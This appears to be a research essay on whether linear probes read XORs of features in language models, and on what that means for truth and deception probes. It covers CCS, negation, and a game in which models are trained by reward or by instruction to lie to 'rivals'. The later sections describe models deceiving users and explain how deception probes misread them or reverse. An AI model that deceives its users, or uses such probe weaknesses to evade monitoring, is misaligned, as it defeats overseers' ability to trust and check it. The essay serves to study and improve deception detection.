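Sharing therefore depends partly on what training rewards. The dispute does not affect Newgas's network, which had a different task, or the theorem about random layers, which involves no training. But it weakens any argument that networks must compute in superposition just because they have more to compute than they have neurons. The evidence that large language models compute in superposition is indirect. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers disturbed a model's activations and found signs that it corrects errors in specific features. In Hänni and colleagues' theory, deep networks that compute in superposition need such correction to keep interference from building up across layers.

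### Chance, interference or usefulness?

Marks's shuffled network did not make the XOR readable, which is evidence that random nonlinear processing alone doesn't explain his result. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees that a readout exists if the layer is wide enough and constructs one from the known weights. As Shi and colleagues note, the theorem does not guarantee that a probe trained on limited examples will find one. Marks also read the activation at the final full stop, so information about both the name and "not" had to reach it through attention. With shuffled weights, attention no longer selects relevant words, and a signal that depends on both features was probably very faint by the time it arrived.

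Fabien Roger ran a cleaner test in reply to Marks. He passed vectors with entries of 1 and −1 through ten random layers, each of which added its output to its input, much as in a language model. A probe could read XORs when the input consisted of many copies of a shorter vector, but not when each feature occupied a single entry. This is probably because copying leaves fewer distinct features in the same number of dimensions, so each pair has a larger effect on each neuron. Roger's features were also far from sparse. He noted that language models often represent information redundantly, but perhaps not enough for this effect.

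Random networks can produce structure that resembles learned features. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) describes an experiment with sparse autoencoders, which approximate each vector by a sum of a few learned directions. Word vectors became easier to approximate this way after passing through a random two-layer network. But the experiment did not test XORs or any other particular combination.

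Another reader of Marks's post suggested interference between computations that share parts of the model. An attention head divides a fixed total of attention among the tokens it reads. If one head helps to carry information about both a and b, then the presence of b may leave less attention for a, and a will leave a weaker trace in the activation. In general we can write the average activation in each case as

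h₀ + a·u + b·v + (a AND b)·δ

where u is the effect of a alone, v is the effect of b alone, and δ is the amount by which b changes the effect of a. If δ points partly outside the plane of u and v, and is large enough to stand out from the noise, a probe can read the AND and therefore also the XOR.

This fits Marks's results well. A small δ would explain why the XOR was much less salient than the name or the negation. Shuffling the weights would destroy the learned attention patterns that compete. δ is also what the probe could still use after Marks centred the plain and negated statements separately.

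Marks gave the most weight to a different explanation, though he had doubts about it. Some ANDs are useful, such as "first name is Michael" AND "last name is Jordan", which picks out a famous person. A model might have many useful features that each correlate slightly with the AND of two unrelated properties, and a probe could add up these weak signals. That would explain why the shuffled network, which has no useful features, failed. But the XOR probes were nearly perfect, which would require either a great many such features or a few with unusually strong correlations. Marks thought both unlikely for a pair as arbitrary as a name and a negation.

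The XORs may be useful. Shah pointed out that "not" reverses the meaning of a statement, so a model might routinely compute XORs with has_not, including some it never needs. This would explain the Alice and Bob case, but not the XOR of "true or false" and "banana or shed" after random text. Usefulness can make a combination readable. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes a one-layer model trained on pairs of factual claims, where the truth of a claim depends on whether its subject and attribute match. The model memorised the facts within about 1,000 training batches, but truth became linearly readable only after about 7,500, at about the time the model began to use the falsity of one claim to improve its predictions about the next.

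A model could also benefit from computing combinations before it needs them. Early layers run before it is settled which combination the later layers will use, so making many available may help. Neuroscientists give a similar reason for mixed selectivity, the tendency of single neurons to respond to several variables at once. Panzeri, Macke and colleagues (2015) explain in *Neural population coding* that if neurons mix variables linearly, the population's activity stays within a few dimensions. Nonlinear mixing spreads it over more dimensions, so later brain areas can extract many kinds of information with simple weighted sums. That would let an animal learn a new rule by changing only the readout, which fits the finding that the macaques' neurons carried the XOR of colour and shape before the animals had learned the rule. But mixing may also make the individual variables harder to recover,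 as it did in a 2015 analysis by Orhan and Ma that Shi and colleagues describe.

Interference between shared computations seems to be the best explanation for XORs as arbitrary as Marks's. It requires only that a trained model's computations are not perfectly separate, and it explains both the low salience and the result from the shuffled network. But nobody seems to have measured δ in a language model and traced it to particular attention heads or neurons. Shah expected networks to contain both accidental and useful combinations, and we cannot tell them apart by a probe's accuracy.

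## How does an unwanted combination get into a trained probe?

Training data can distinguish two functions only if the functions give different labels to some training example. Suppose the three features are deception, an instruction to deceive and role-play, and the training data contain only honest answers with neither an instruction nor role-play, and deceptive answers with both. The 64 functions that fit these data differ only on the six feature combinations missing from them.

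Of the 64 functions, only "deceptive" itself is right on all six missing cases. Twenty are wrong on exactly three, and one is wrong on all six. This is called aliasing, where different properties have the same label on every training example and so can't be distinguished using the labels. The count isn't enough to predict which function a probe will learn, because some of the 64 may not be readable from the activations, and training is more likely to produce some readable functions than others.

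The mistakes depend on the function and on how role-play appears in the training data:

| Role-play in training | Function that fits | Mistake in use |
|---|---|---|
| In every deceptive example, in no honest one | deceptive AND role-play | Misses deception without role-play |
| In every deceptive example, in no honest one | deceptive OR role-play | Flags honest role-play |
| In no example | deceptive AND NOT role-play | Misses deception in role-play |
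| In no example | deceptive OR role-play | Flags honest role-play |
| In no example | deceptive XOR role-play | Reverses every verdict in role-play |

The XOR fits the training labels only when role-play is constant across the training data. If the model never plays a role in training, the XOR equals "deceptive" on every example. Once the model does play a role, the XOR flags every honest answer and misses every deceptive one.

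Near-reversals happen in practice. In one test by von Klinski and colleagues, the model gets a sum and an instruction to put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer breaks the instruction, and the wrong answer obeys it. On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes had AUROCs between 0.03 and 0.39. A probe that had partly learned "obeys the instruction" would produce this reversal. An XOR doesn't seem to be the cause, because truth and obedience always have opposite values in this test, so their XOR is always "yes" and a probe for it would score 0.5. To detect an XOR, you need a test in which the nuisance feature has one value throughout, different from its value in training.

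### A nuisance feature that never varies

A real probe gives some weight to every direction that helps separate the training examples, rather than picking one function from a list. Marks used this fact to argue that readable XORs should ruin linear probes.

Code each feature as +1 for yes and −1 for no. Let a be the target, such as "deceptive", and b a nuisance feature. The product ab is +1 when the two agree and −1 when they differ, so a probe that reads ab also reads the XOR, with the sign reversed. Suppose the activation is

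h = αa·e₁ + γb·e₂ + βab·e₃ + noise

where e₁, e₂ and e₃ are perpendicular directions of length 1. The numbers α, γ and β are the saliences of the target, the nuisance feature and their XOR.

Now suppose b = 1 in every training example. Then ab = a, so the target's direction and the XOR's direction both carry the label. The difference between the two class averages is 2αe₁ + 2βe₃, and a difference-of-means probe therefore has weights proportional to α and β. Logistic regression finds the same direction if the noise is equally strong in every direction. With the threshold halfway between the classes, the average score is

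s = α·(αa) + β·(βab) = (α² + β²b)a

In training this is +(α² + β²) for one class and −(α² + β²) for the other. When b flips to −1, the scores become ±(α² − β²). The flip therefore multiplies the separation between the classes by

(α² − β²)/(α² + β²)

The saliences enter as squares because the XOR's salience counts twice, once in the activation and once in the weight that the probe learned. The table shows the effect on a probe that was 99.9 percent accurate in training, with each class centred three standard deviations from the threshold:

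| Saliences | Separation left after b flips | Accuracy after b flips |
|---|---|---|
| α = β/2 | −0.6 | 3.6% |
| α = β | 0 | 50% |
| α = 2β | 0.6 | 96.4% |
| α = 3β | 0.8 | 99.2% |
| α = 10β | 0.98 | 99.8% |

Marks first considered a model that makes every XOR as salient as the features it combines. A probe trained on film reviews should then drop to chance on product reviews, because "is about a film" never varied in training. But linear probes often transfer reasonably well, and tend to get gradually worse as new data become less like the training data. So at least one of the argument's assumptions must be wrong for real models.

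### From Alice to Bob, and from plain to negated

In his own experiment, Marks trained a truth probe only on statements that began with "Alice:" and found that it worked well on those that began with "Bob:". Another probe, trained only on plain statements, worked much less well on negated ones. Lennart Bürger and colleagues later studied this failure.

Linear probes could read the relevant XOR in both cases, so readability alone doesn't predict whether a probe will transfer. Salience probably explains the difference. The XOR of truth and the speaker's name has no obvious use, so there is little reason for it to be prominent in the model. The XOR of truth and "not" corresponds to whether the city and the country belong together ("close association"), which the model must compute to judge the statement.

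Results from LLaMA-2-13B fit this account. Marks and Tegmark plotted the direction that separates true from false statements, separately for plain and negated statements. The two directions were opposite in early layers, then became roughly perpendicular, and were aligned in later layers. In the notation above, plain statements separate along (α, β) and negated ones along (α, −β), so the cosine of the angle between the directions is (α² − β²)/(α² + β²), the same factor as before.

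Opposite directions mean close association is far more salient than truth, perpendicular directions mean the two are equally salient, and aligned directions mean truth dominates. Marks and Tegmark interpret this in much the same way, with the model computing association first and truth becoming salient later. So a probe trained on the same plain statements could label negated ones backwards, do no better than chance, or work well, depending on the layer.

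### Why the target often wins

Shah's main reply to Marks was that basic features are more salient than XORs. If XORs arise by accident, they should be weak, and if the model computes them because they are occasionally useful, it should still use more of its capacity for the features it uses most often.

Interference between shared computations is probably the best explanation for the most arbitrary XORs, and it should have very little effect on transfer. If b shifts the effect of a in a perpendicular direction, by one tenth of that effect's size, a probe trained at one value of b loses at most about 1 percent of its separation at the other value. But if the noise is low enough, another probe could still read the XOR almost perfectly.

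Low salience protects a logistic regression probe less than it protects a difference-of-means probe. Marks and Tegmark show that for normally distributed data, logistic regression gives more weight to directions with less noise. An XOR with low salience but very little noise can therefore do as much damage as a salient one. Suppose α = 2β but the noise along the XOR's direction has half the standard deviation of the noise along the target's. Logistic regression then gives the XOR four times as much weight relative to the target as the difference of means does. When b flips, the logistic regression probe's separation falls to zero, while the difference-of-means probe keeps 0.6 of its separation.

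Combinations of many features also seem to be less salient, which matters for the probe's reliability. Suppose n nuisance features are constant in training. The target can form a product with any subset of them, which gives 2ⁿ functions that all fit the labels (including the target alone, from the empty subset). If these functions were all equally salient, flipping a single nuisance feature would reverse exactly half of them, and the separation would be zero however large n was. This is the strongest version of Marks's argument.

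Now suppose only the target's products with a single nuisance feature are readable, each again as salient as the target. With 99 nuisance features, the probe spreads its weight over 100 functions. Flipping one feature reverses one function and leaves 0.98 of the separation, flipping ten leaves 0.8, and flipping 50 leaves none. People usually see this kind of gradual decline, which suggests that linear probes could keep working despite many two-way XORs, as long as XORs of many features are faint or absent.

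Newgas predicted in *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem* that probes would still generalise, for a different reason. Most probes are trained with regularisation, a penalty on large weights, and the XOR needs larger weights than a. In the toy network with neuron classes P, Q, R and N, the readout for a is 4P + (8/3)Q − 4R − (8/3)N, and the readout for the XOR is (20/3)(Q + R) − (40/3)N. If we spread each coefficient over the neurons in its class, the sum of squared weights is about 12 times as large for the XOR as for a. A penalty on squared weights therefore favours a, but a penalty on their absolute values can sometimes favour the XOR.

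Regularisation may instead favour a mixture of these two readouts, because a mixture may need even smaller weights. Suppose a probe is trained only on examples with b off and fits them exactly with the smallest possible sum of squared weights. If we ignore the other inputs, the probe keeps about 87 percent of its separation when b turns on. But b also raises the score of a "no" example from 0 to 0.48, just below a threshold of 0.5, and that of a "yes" example from 1 to 1.35. The scores rise because the neurons in class P respond to both features, so the directions of a and b overlap, and the XOR has little effect here.

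A probe can react to a nuisance feature even when the training data are balanced, if the feature's direction overlaps with the target's. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) shows this in an experiment with artificial vectors of 256 numbers. When the directions did not overlap, standard probes reacted to the nuisance feature only if it was correlated with the target in training. When the directions overlapped, the probes reacted to it even though the two features were uncorrelated. As the overlap grew, a measure of this sensitivity rose by 0.83 to 0.87, while decoding performance on the target changed by at most 0.03. The artificial data were very noisy, and the effect was much smaller for logistic regression on a real dataset in which the target was easier to decode.

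### Does training prefer simple functions?

A theorem also supports the view that probes tend to learn the target rather than its XORs. In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023) study what networks learn when some combinations of inputs never occur in training. They write each function of +1 and −1 inputs as a sum of products. The function's degree is the largest number of inputs in any one product, so a has degree 1 and ab has degree 2.

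One of their models is a layer of random neurons with a trained linear readout, much like a linear probe on random features. They prove that, for suitable activation functions and enough neurons, the readout approaches the function with the least weight on high-degree products as the number of inputs d grows. If b is constant in training, this function is a rather than ab. The reason is again the size of the weights. The random neurons represent a product more weakly the more inputs it has, and each extra input multiplies the squared weights needed to read the product by roughly d. The preference is weaker for ReLU neurons, and with only 15 inputs the trained model still gave a little weight to the higher-degree products.

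But the simplest function isn't always the right one. In one of their experiments the correct answer was x₀x₁, the XOR of two inputs up to sign, and the training data left out the cases where both inputs were −1. The networks learned something close to x₀ + x₁ − 1, which is correct on the training cases and wrong on the missing ones. A truth probe faces a similar problem if the model computes the truth of a negated statement by combining association with "not". On statements without "not", association gives the same labels as truth and may be the simpler function to read.

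Simplicity also depends on the learner. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) describes a Transformer, the kind of network used in language models, trained on bit strings whose last five bits never changed. The lowest-degree function that fits such data ignores those five bits. The Transformer instead learned the AND of all the bits, apparently because that is easier for this kind of network to compute. This result comes from training a whole network rather than a linear probe, but it shows that a learner can depend on a feature that never varied in training.

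### A new kind of failure, or ordinary correlation?

Marks described readable XORs as a "qualitatively new" reason for probes to fail. Before his experiment, he had mainly worried about correlations between the target and other features. For instance, many of the world's large cities are in China, so in a careless list of statements about cities, those containing the word "China" might be true more often than the rest. He had balanced his data to prevent this. A feature that never varies in the training data can't be correlated with the target, so he would not have expected it to affect the probe.

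Shah disagreed, arguing that if b is constant in the training data, then a and a XOR b are perfectly correlated, up to sign, so a probe that gives weight to the XOR has picked up an ordinary spurious correlation. Marks accepted the restatement, but said that his point was about data with no spurious correlations among the *basic* features.

Shah also thought the problem had a precedent, and cited *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a paper he had co-written. It describes a hypothetical AI system that learns to schedule a user's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. The user always meets friends in restaurants, so "book a restaurant" and "book what the user prefers" give the same results in training. Once the pandemic starts, the results differ. The absence of a pandemic was one of a great many facts that had been constant in training, and the paper notes that varying them all would be hard.

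Marks replied that failures of this sort usually come from ordinary correlations. In another example from Shah's paper, an agent learned to collect shields in a game where monsters were almost always present, and kept collecting them when there were no monsters. Marks attributed this to the correlation between collecting shields and getting a high score. He predicted that an agent trained with monsters but with useless shields would not collect them. An agent that had learned to value "monster present XOR high score" would be much stranger.

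An image experiment supports part of each view. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) trained a network to distinguish cats from dogs in tinted photographs. Most were bluish and a minority greenish, and the tint was unrelated to the animal. Accuracy fell by roughly 20 percent or more when every test photograph was greenish. They traced the failure to a correlation in the training data between the animal and one component of the difference between two colour channels. The cause was a spurious correlation, as Shah would expect, but a check for a correlation between tint and animal would not have found it.

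Shah seems to be right about the statistics. The XOR gets into the probe because it predicts the training labels, and no new principle is needed to explain that. But Marks's distinction matters in practice when checking a dataset. A constant nuisance feature is uncorrelated with the label, so it's also necessary to check that the feature varies within each class. Any one dataset has many more constant features, such as the language, conversation length and kind of task, than features that accidentally correlate with the label.

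Balancing a dataset against a *known* nuisance feature, which is the usual remedy, also deals with that feature's XOR with deception. If b is present in half of the examples of each class, then ab agrees with the label only half the time, and its contribution to the difference of means averages to zero. All four combinations of a and b are then in the data, so "deceptive" is the only function of these two features that fits the labels. Marks thought it would be impossible to balance a dataset against every Boolean function of every feature, but the task becomes unmanageable only if XORs of many features are salient, and the evidence so far suggests that they usually aren't.

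More depends on which combinations are useful to the model. The transfer from "Alice" to "Bob" is reassuring about arbitrary pairs of features, but a model that plays characters may well need to represent the combination of deception and role-play, to distinguish a false statement that is part of the act from an attempt to mislead the user. That combination could be as salient as close association is for negated statements. Nobody seems to have measured the two saliences for deception and role-play in a current model, but a researcher could estimate their ratio by comparing the direction that separates honest from deceptive answers with and without role-play.

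## What have truth probes learned instead of truth?

A truth probe trained in only one kind of context may learn the product of truth and a context feature, each coded as +1 or −1, instead of truth. Researchers have found such products in several experiments. The context feature was the last word of the text in the earliest experiments, the presence of "not" in later ones, and the identity of the person asking in the most recent.

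### Probes trained without labels

A truth probe normally needs examples that someone has labeled true or false. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels, because people may be unable to supply them for the hardest questions. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that "Yes" and "No" cannot both be the right answer. It has four steps:

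1. Turn each question into a contrast pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run both texts through the model and save the activation at the last token.
3. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. Otherwise the probe could simply read the last word.
4. Train a linear probe that gives the two texts probabilities p₊ and p₋ of being true. Choose the weights that minimise the following loss, averaged over all pairs:

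(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second stops the probe from giving both texts a probability of 0.5. Without labels, the method doesn't identify which of the two groups is the true one, so Burns and colleagues reported whichever assignment had the higher accuracy.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was 71.2 percent accurate, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers and 83.7 percent for logistic regression trained with labels. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the prompts, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. The probe seemed to detect information about the correct answer in the model, even when the model's own answer was wrong.

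In a contrast pair, a text is true when its last word matches the right answer to the question. "Are cats mammals? Yes" is true because the right answer is yes, and "Are sharks mammals? No" is true because the right answer is no. Correctness is therefore a combination of two features, the right answer and the last word. In a comment on Marks's post, *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, Shah described truth in this setup as "fundamentally an XOR".

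Any other property of the question can agree or disagree with the last word. Suppose a probe gives p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0 if the question mentions an animal, and p₊ = 0 and p₋ = 1 if it doesn't. Both terms of the loss are then zero for every pair, although the probe does not detect truth.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that for every yes-no property of the questions, there is a probe with zero loss. With 1,000 questions, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such properties, one for each way to label the questions yes or no. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can read all these properties from a model's activations, but the loss doesn't favor truth over any other property that it can read.

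This Google DeepMind paper led to the disagreement between Marks and Shah. In its best-known experiment, the researchers gave Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, each film review twice, once labelled positive and once labelled negative. CCS classified the reviews well on these prompts. The researchers then added "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half, and accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 percent. They had trained 50 CCS probes that differed only in their random starting weights, and a substantial number now identified the added word with 100 percent accuracy.

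Step 3 did not prevent this because subtracting the averages removes the last word from the activations but not its product with "banana". Similarly, Marks could still read has_alice XOR has_not after centring.

In a second, more realistic experiment, the prompt included a sentence such as "Alice thinks it is positive" and ended with "I think it is" followed by one of the two labels. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may only have checked whether Alice's word matched the last word, which is a simpler explanation than a representation of Alice's beliefs. Both explanations give the same label on every example, because the label is the product of the two words when "positive" is coded as +1 and "negative" as −1.

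The third experiment avoided this problem because Alice never stated an opinion on the text in question. The prompt only explained that she always gives the wrong answer about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes tracked the answer Alice would give on texts about companies, but still did well on other topics. Two standard unsupervised methods mostly tracked the correct answer here, though both had tracked the added word and Alice's stated opinion in the earlier experiments.

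CCS may therefore have worked in the original study because correctness, or something correlated with it, happened to be salient. Marks suspected that small models could do quite well on film reviews using cruder products, such as whether "great" in the review goes with "positive" at the end. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) similarly argues that step 3 removes the most salient difference between the texts of a pair, but the next most salient difference may not be knowledge.

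Truth probes can still learn other features instead of truth in newer models. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) tested CCS and other methods on Llama 3.1 8B. The tests used solutions to maths problems with added features, such as punctuation, tense and flattery of the user, that were uncorrelated with correctness. These features lowered performance, and the most salient ones lowered it most. On a set of political claims, most methods found political leaning instead of truth, even though the prompt specified truth. Combining CCS with a labeled set of easy questions helped only sometimes.

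Truth labels would have ruled out "banana", because the added word matches the labels on only half of the examples. But if a labeled training set contains only one kind of context, it can fail to rule out a product of truth and context.

### Statements with and without "not"

Early truth probes often failed on negated statements, including one that Marks trained on plain statements about cities. In 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann also reported that existing probes did not generalise to negation, and questioned whether those probes measured a model's beliefs at all.

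Lennart Bürger and colleagues proposed in 2024 that two directions are involved. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, write their model as

h ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τp·t_P

Here μ is the average activation for the dataset, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is a general truth direction, and t_P is a polarity-sensitive direction whose coefficient τp is the product of truth and context. For statements about cities, this product is +1 when the city and the country belong together, so it is the "close association" property from earlier sections.

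True and false statements therefore differ along t_G + t_P when they are plain and along t_G − t_P when they are negated. Half the sum of these two directions is t_G and half their difference is t_P, so adding negated statements to the training data separates truth from association.

The problem seems to have shrunk as models improved. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negations of the same statements:

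| Model | Topics on which probes did better than chance |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0 of 6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 6 of 6 |

Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a lenient standard. They concluded that Levinstein and Herrmann had blamed the probes for a limitation of the models. This is plausible, because the four kinds of probe Bao and colleagues tried differed little on the stronger models. But the training data also matter, because labels on plain statements alone cannot distinguish truth from association.

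### A game with allies and rivals

Developers can easily anticipate negation and include it in training data. Varying whether the model has a reason to lie is harder, because they may have no confirmed examples of its lies. Dylan Jayabahu's *The Truth Was Never Gone* examines this situation in a game simple enough that the truth is always known.

The system prompt states a secret bit, for instance that an access flag is set to 1. The user then claims to be the model's ally or its rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and give a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, and the letters and their meanings change on every trial, so that a probe can't find the bit by reading a particular letter. If L means 0 and K means 1, the labels for one secret bit are:

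| | An ally asks | A rival asks |
|---|---|---|
| True bit | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | 1 | 0 |
| Prescribed letter | K | L |

The context feature is the user's role. If we code an ally as +1 and a rival as −1, and the bit's two values as +1 and −1, the prescribed answer is the product of truth and role.

Jayabahu trained logistic regression probes to predict the true bit from the activation at the last token of the prompt. The training data for the "ally-trained" probes included only trials with allies, while the data for the "mixed-trained" probes included trials with allies and rivals. Jayabahu then tested both kinds of probe on new trials with rivals.

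On every ally trial, the true bit equals the prescribed answer. A probe trained there to find the truth is therefore identical to one trained there to find the prescribed answer, and gives the same scores. On rival trials the two labels are opposite. Swapping the positive and negative examples turns an AUROC of A into 1 − A, and it follows that

AUROC for the truth + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1

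This holds for any model and any layer, because it depends only on the labels. If an ally-trained probe has an AUROC of 0.1 as a truth probe, it has an AUROC of 0.9 as a probe for the prescribed answer. You'd expect a score far below 0.5 if the probe reads the prescribed answer, even when the truth is as easy to read as before. Such a score therefore doesn't by itself show that a deceptive model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

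Some of the models learned to deceive through reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to earn more reward. In the original scheme, a true answer to an ally earned +1 and a false one −1, while a false answer to a rival earned +1.5 and a true one −2. Other models only had an instruction to deceive rivals. These are some of the results at the final layer:

| Model | Why it deceives | Rivals it lies to | AUROC, ally-trained | AUROC, mixed-trained |
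|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Reward | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reward | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Reward | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Instruction | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Instruction | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, second version | Reward | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral 7B | Reward | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The first row averages three training runs. In all three, the ally-trained probe ranked the rival trials in almost exactly the reverse of the correct order, while the mixed-trained probe ranked them perfectly. So the true bit was still linearly decodable. It can't have been derived from just the prescribed answer and the user's role, because the truth is the XOR of those two and no weighted sum of them alone gives it.

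The comparison isn't entirely fair because the mixed-trained probes had 700 training examples and the ally-trained ones about 350. No comparison used equal numbers. The larger training set may explain part of the improvement, but it can hardly explain the reversal. More ally trials would not add any cases in which the truth and the prescribed answer differ, and a probe that only lacked data would score near 0.5, not near 0.

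A more serious limitation is that the prompt contains the secret bit, so the mixed-trained probe may be reading a copy of that bit rather than what the model believes about the world.

The last two models in the table had not learned the game. They always gave rivals the same bit, which was false about half the time. Although the prescribed answer was still the opposite of the truth, their ally-trained probes mostly read the truth. This suggests that a probe reverses only if the model computes the prescribed answer, but two models are not much evidence.

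The share of rivals a model lies to poorly predicts whether its probe will reverse. The instructed Gemma model lied to 80 percent of rivals, and its probe reversed completely. In three training runs of Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's AUROC stayed at 1.000 until the model was lying to more than 90 percent of rivals, then dropped to almost 0 within a few checkpoints.

The angle between the two probes' directions is no better at predicting reversal. In the previous section's simple model, with equal noise in every direction, the ally-trained probe should reverse once the prescribed answer is more salient than the truth, which is when the cosine of the angle between its direction and the truth direction falls below 0.71. We can test this if we assume that the mixed-trained probe points along the truth direction. At the final layer, the cosine was 0.53 for the reward-trained Gemma model, whose probe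 reversed, and 0.59 for Mistral, whose probe did not. Since the simple model predicts reversal in both cases, two saliences are evidently not enough to describe a real probe.

### Two probes that agree on honest answers

Another experiment compared two ally-trained probes on the same activations. Jayabahu tested the same Llama 3.1 8B model with 15 versions he wrote of the instruction to deceive rivals. In this version of the game, the model answered with the bit itself. A "frozen" probe was trained on ally trials under one reference instruction, then scored the rival trials under the other 14. For each of those 14, a "refitted" probe was trained on ally trials under that instruction and scored the same rival trials.

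The frozen probe had an AUROC between 0.875 and 1.000 under every instruction, while the refitted probes ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. The refitted probes' low scores are therefore not good evidence that certain instructions make the model hide the truth.

The strictest instruction, which told the model to apply the rule to every request from a rival, produced the largest difference. Both probes were 100 percent accurate on held-out ally trials, but on rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. Only the choice of probe could explain this difference, since the model and activations were the same. No test on honest answers would have revealed it.

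A frozen probe isn't always the better choice, though. A probe trained on both allies and rivals in the original game scored as low as 0.282 when the same reward-trained Gemma model had to infer the bit, while a probe trained on the new task reached 1.000. So even this mixed training produced a direction that worked in the original game but did not represent truth in general.

### When the model has to work out the answer

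The inferred version of the game tests whether a probe only copies the bit from the prompt. The prompt might say that queue P holds 74 items and queue Q holds 21, and that the overflow bit is 1 if P holds fewer than Q, which makes the bit 0. Other prompts swap the numbers or replace "fewer" with "more". The bit is therefore the XOR of two features, which queue is longer and whether the rule says "fewer" or "more".

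In a Gemma 2 9B model instructed to deceive rivals, a mixed-trained probe stayed at chance through layer 16 of 42 and reached 1.000 by layer 24. When the prompt stated the bit, a probe read it perfectly by layer 4. The delay is good evidence that the mixed-trained probe reads something the model has computed. A probe trained on two of the four templates for these questions also scored 0.93 to 0.98 on the other two from layer 28 on.

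This experiment also shows that two features can be perfectly readable while their XOR is not, even when the model will need the XOR later. At layers 8 and 16, probes read both component features with an AUROC of 1.000, but a probe for their XOR scored 0.442 and 0.530. The XOR probe had about 1,400 training examples, so it might have missed a very faint signal.

Jayabahu then deliberately produced a reversal by training a mixed probe only on prompts with the "more" version of the rule, where the bit depends only on which number is larger. When the rule changed to "fewer", the probe's AUROC was exactly 0 at layers 16 and 20. At layer 28, the same kind of probe scored 0.939 on the "fewer" prompts, presumably because the bit had become more salient than the order of the numbers.

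However, the inferred version has not reproduced the main result. Three attempts to train a model with rewards failed to make it lie reliably about an inferred bit. One instructed Gemma model lied to only 55 percent of rivals and gave correct answers to only 73 percent of allies.

### Does the ally-trained probe read the answer?

If an ally-trained probe detects the answer the model is about to give, pushing the activations along the probe's direction should change that answer. Jayabahu tested this by adding multiples of each probe's direction to the activations of the instructed Gemma model at layer 32. On rival trials where the true bit was 1, pushing along the ally-trained direction produced between 16 and 93 percent truthful answers, depending on the size and sign of the push. The mixed-trained direction produced between 37 and 52 percent. On the reward-trained Gemma model, the mixed-trained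 direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

The probe that detected the truth more accurately had less influence on the answer. This is consistent with the ally-trained probe detecting something close to the prescribed answer, but doesn't prove it. The push was the same on every trial, so it could have made the model favour "1" over "0" regardless of the truth.

### How well do truth probes transfer?

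Other studies have found more favourable results. Bao and colleagues trained probes on plain and negated statements and tested them on statements joined by "and" or "or". On Llama 3.1 8B, every kind of probe did better than chance on every topic, though some topics were harder with "or". The probes also transferred to multiple-choice questions and short factual questions. On a set of statements about animals, the same probes scored 1.0 on the trained network but between 0.50 and 0.58 on one with random weights, so they were not just finding patterns in the wording.

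Long and colleagues found that probes transferred similarly to joined statements and to less tidy factual claims. On Gemma 2 9B, a probe based on Bürger and colleagues' two directions performed more consistently across layers than ordinary logistic regression.

Good transfer to joined statements and ordinary questions is evidence that truth probes detect more than a topic or a sentence pattern. But none of these tests required the model to deceive anyone. In such tests, "this is true" and "this is what an honest assistant should say" always have the same label, so good transfer can't show which of the two a probe detects.

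Long and colleagues did test deception, asking Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B to judge statements as true or false with an instruction to be truthful, an instruction to be deceptive, or neither. Under the deceptive instruction, accuracy on plain statements fell from 97 to 10 percent for Llama and from 98 to 16 percent for Gemma. Linear probes could predict the instructed answer in all three conditions, most accurately in the middle or later layers. Long and colleagues suggest that the middle layers still represent the facts and that later layers switch the output.

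The truth direction may flip under a deceptive instruction, but the experiment does not show this because it used a separate probe for each instruction. Under the deceptive instruction, the instructed answer is always the opposite of the truth, so reversing the sign of a probe for one gives a probe for the other. The experiment does show that a linear probe can still separate true from false statements under a deceptive instruction. Testing whether the direction flips would require training a probe under the honest instruction and testing it under the deceptive one.

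Long and colleagues also decomposed the activations into sparse features and found that the deceptive instruction changed them substantially, mainly in the early and middle layers. The truthful and neutral instructions produced similar features. But the comparison used averages over whole datasets that mixed true and false statements. A difference between these averages mostly shows that the model represents the instruction. A reversal of the truth direction would largely cancel out, because it moves true and false statements in opposite directions.

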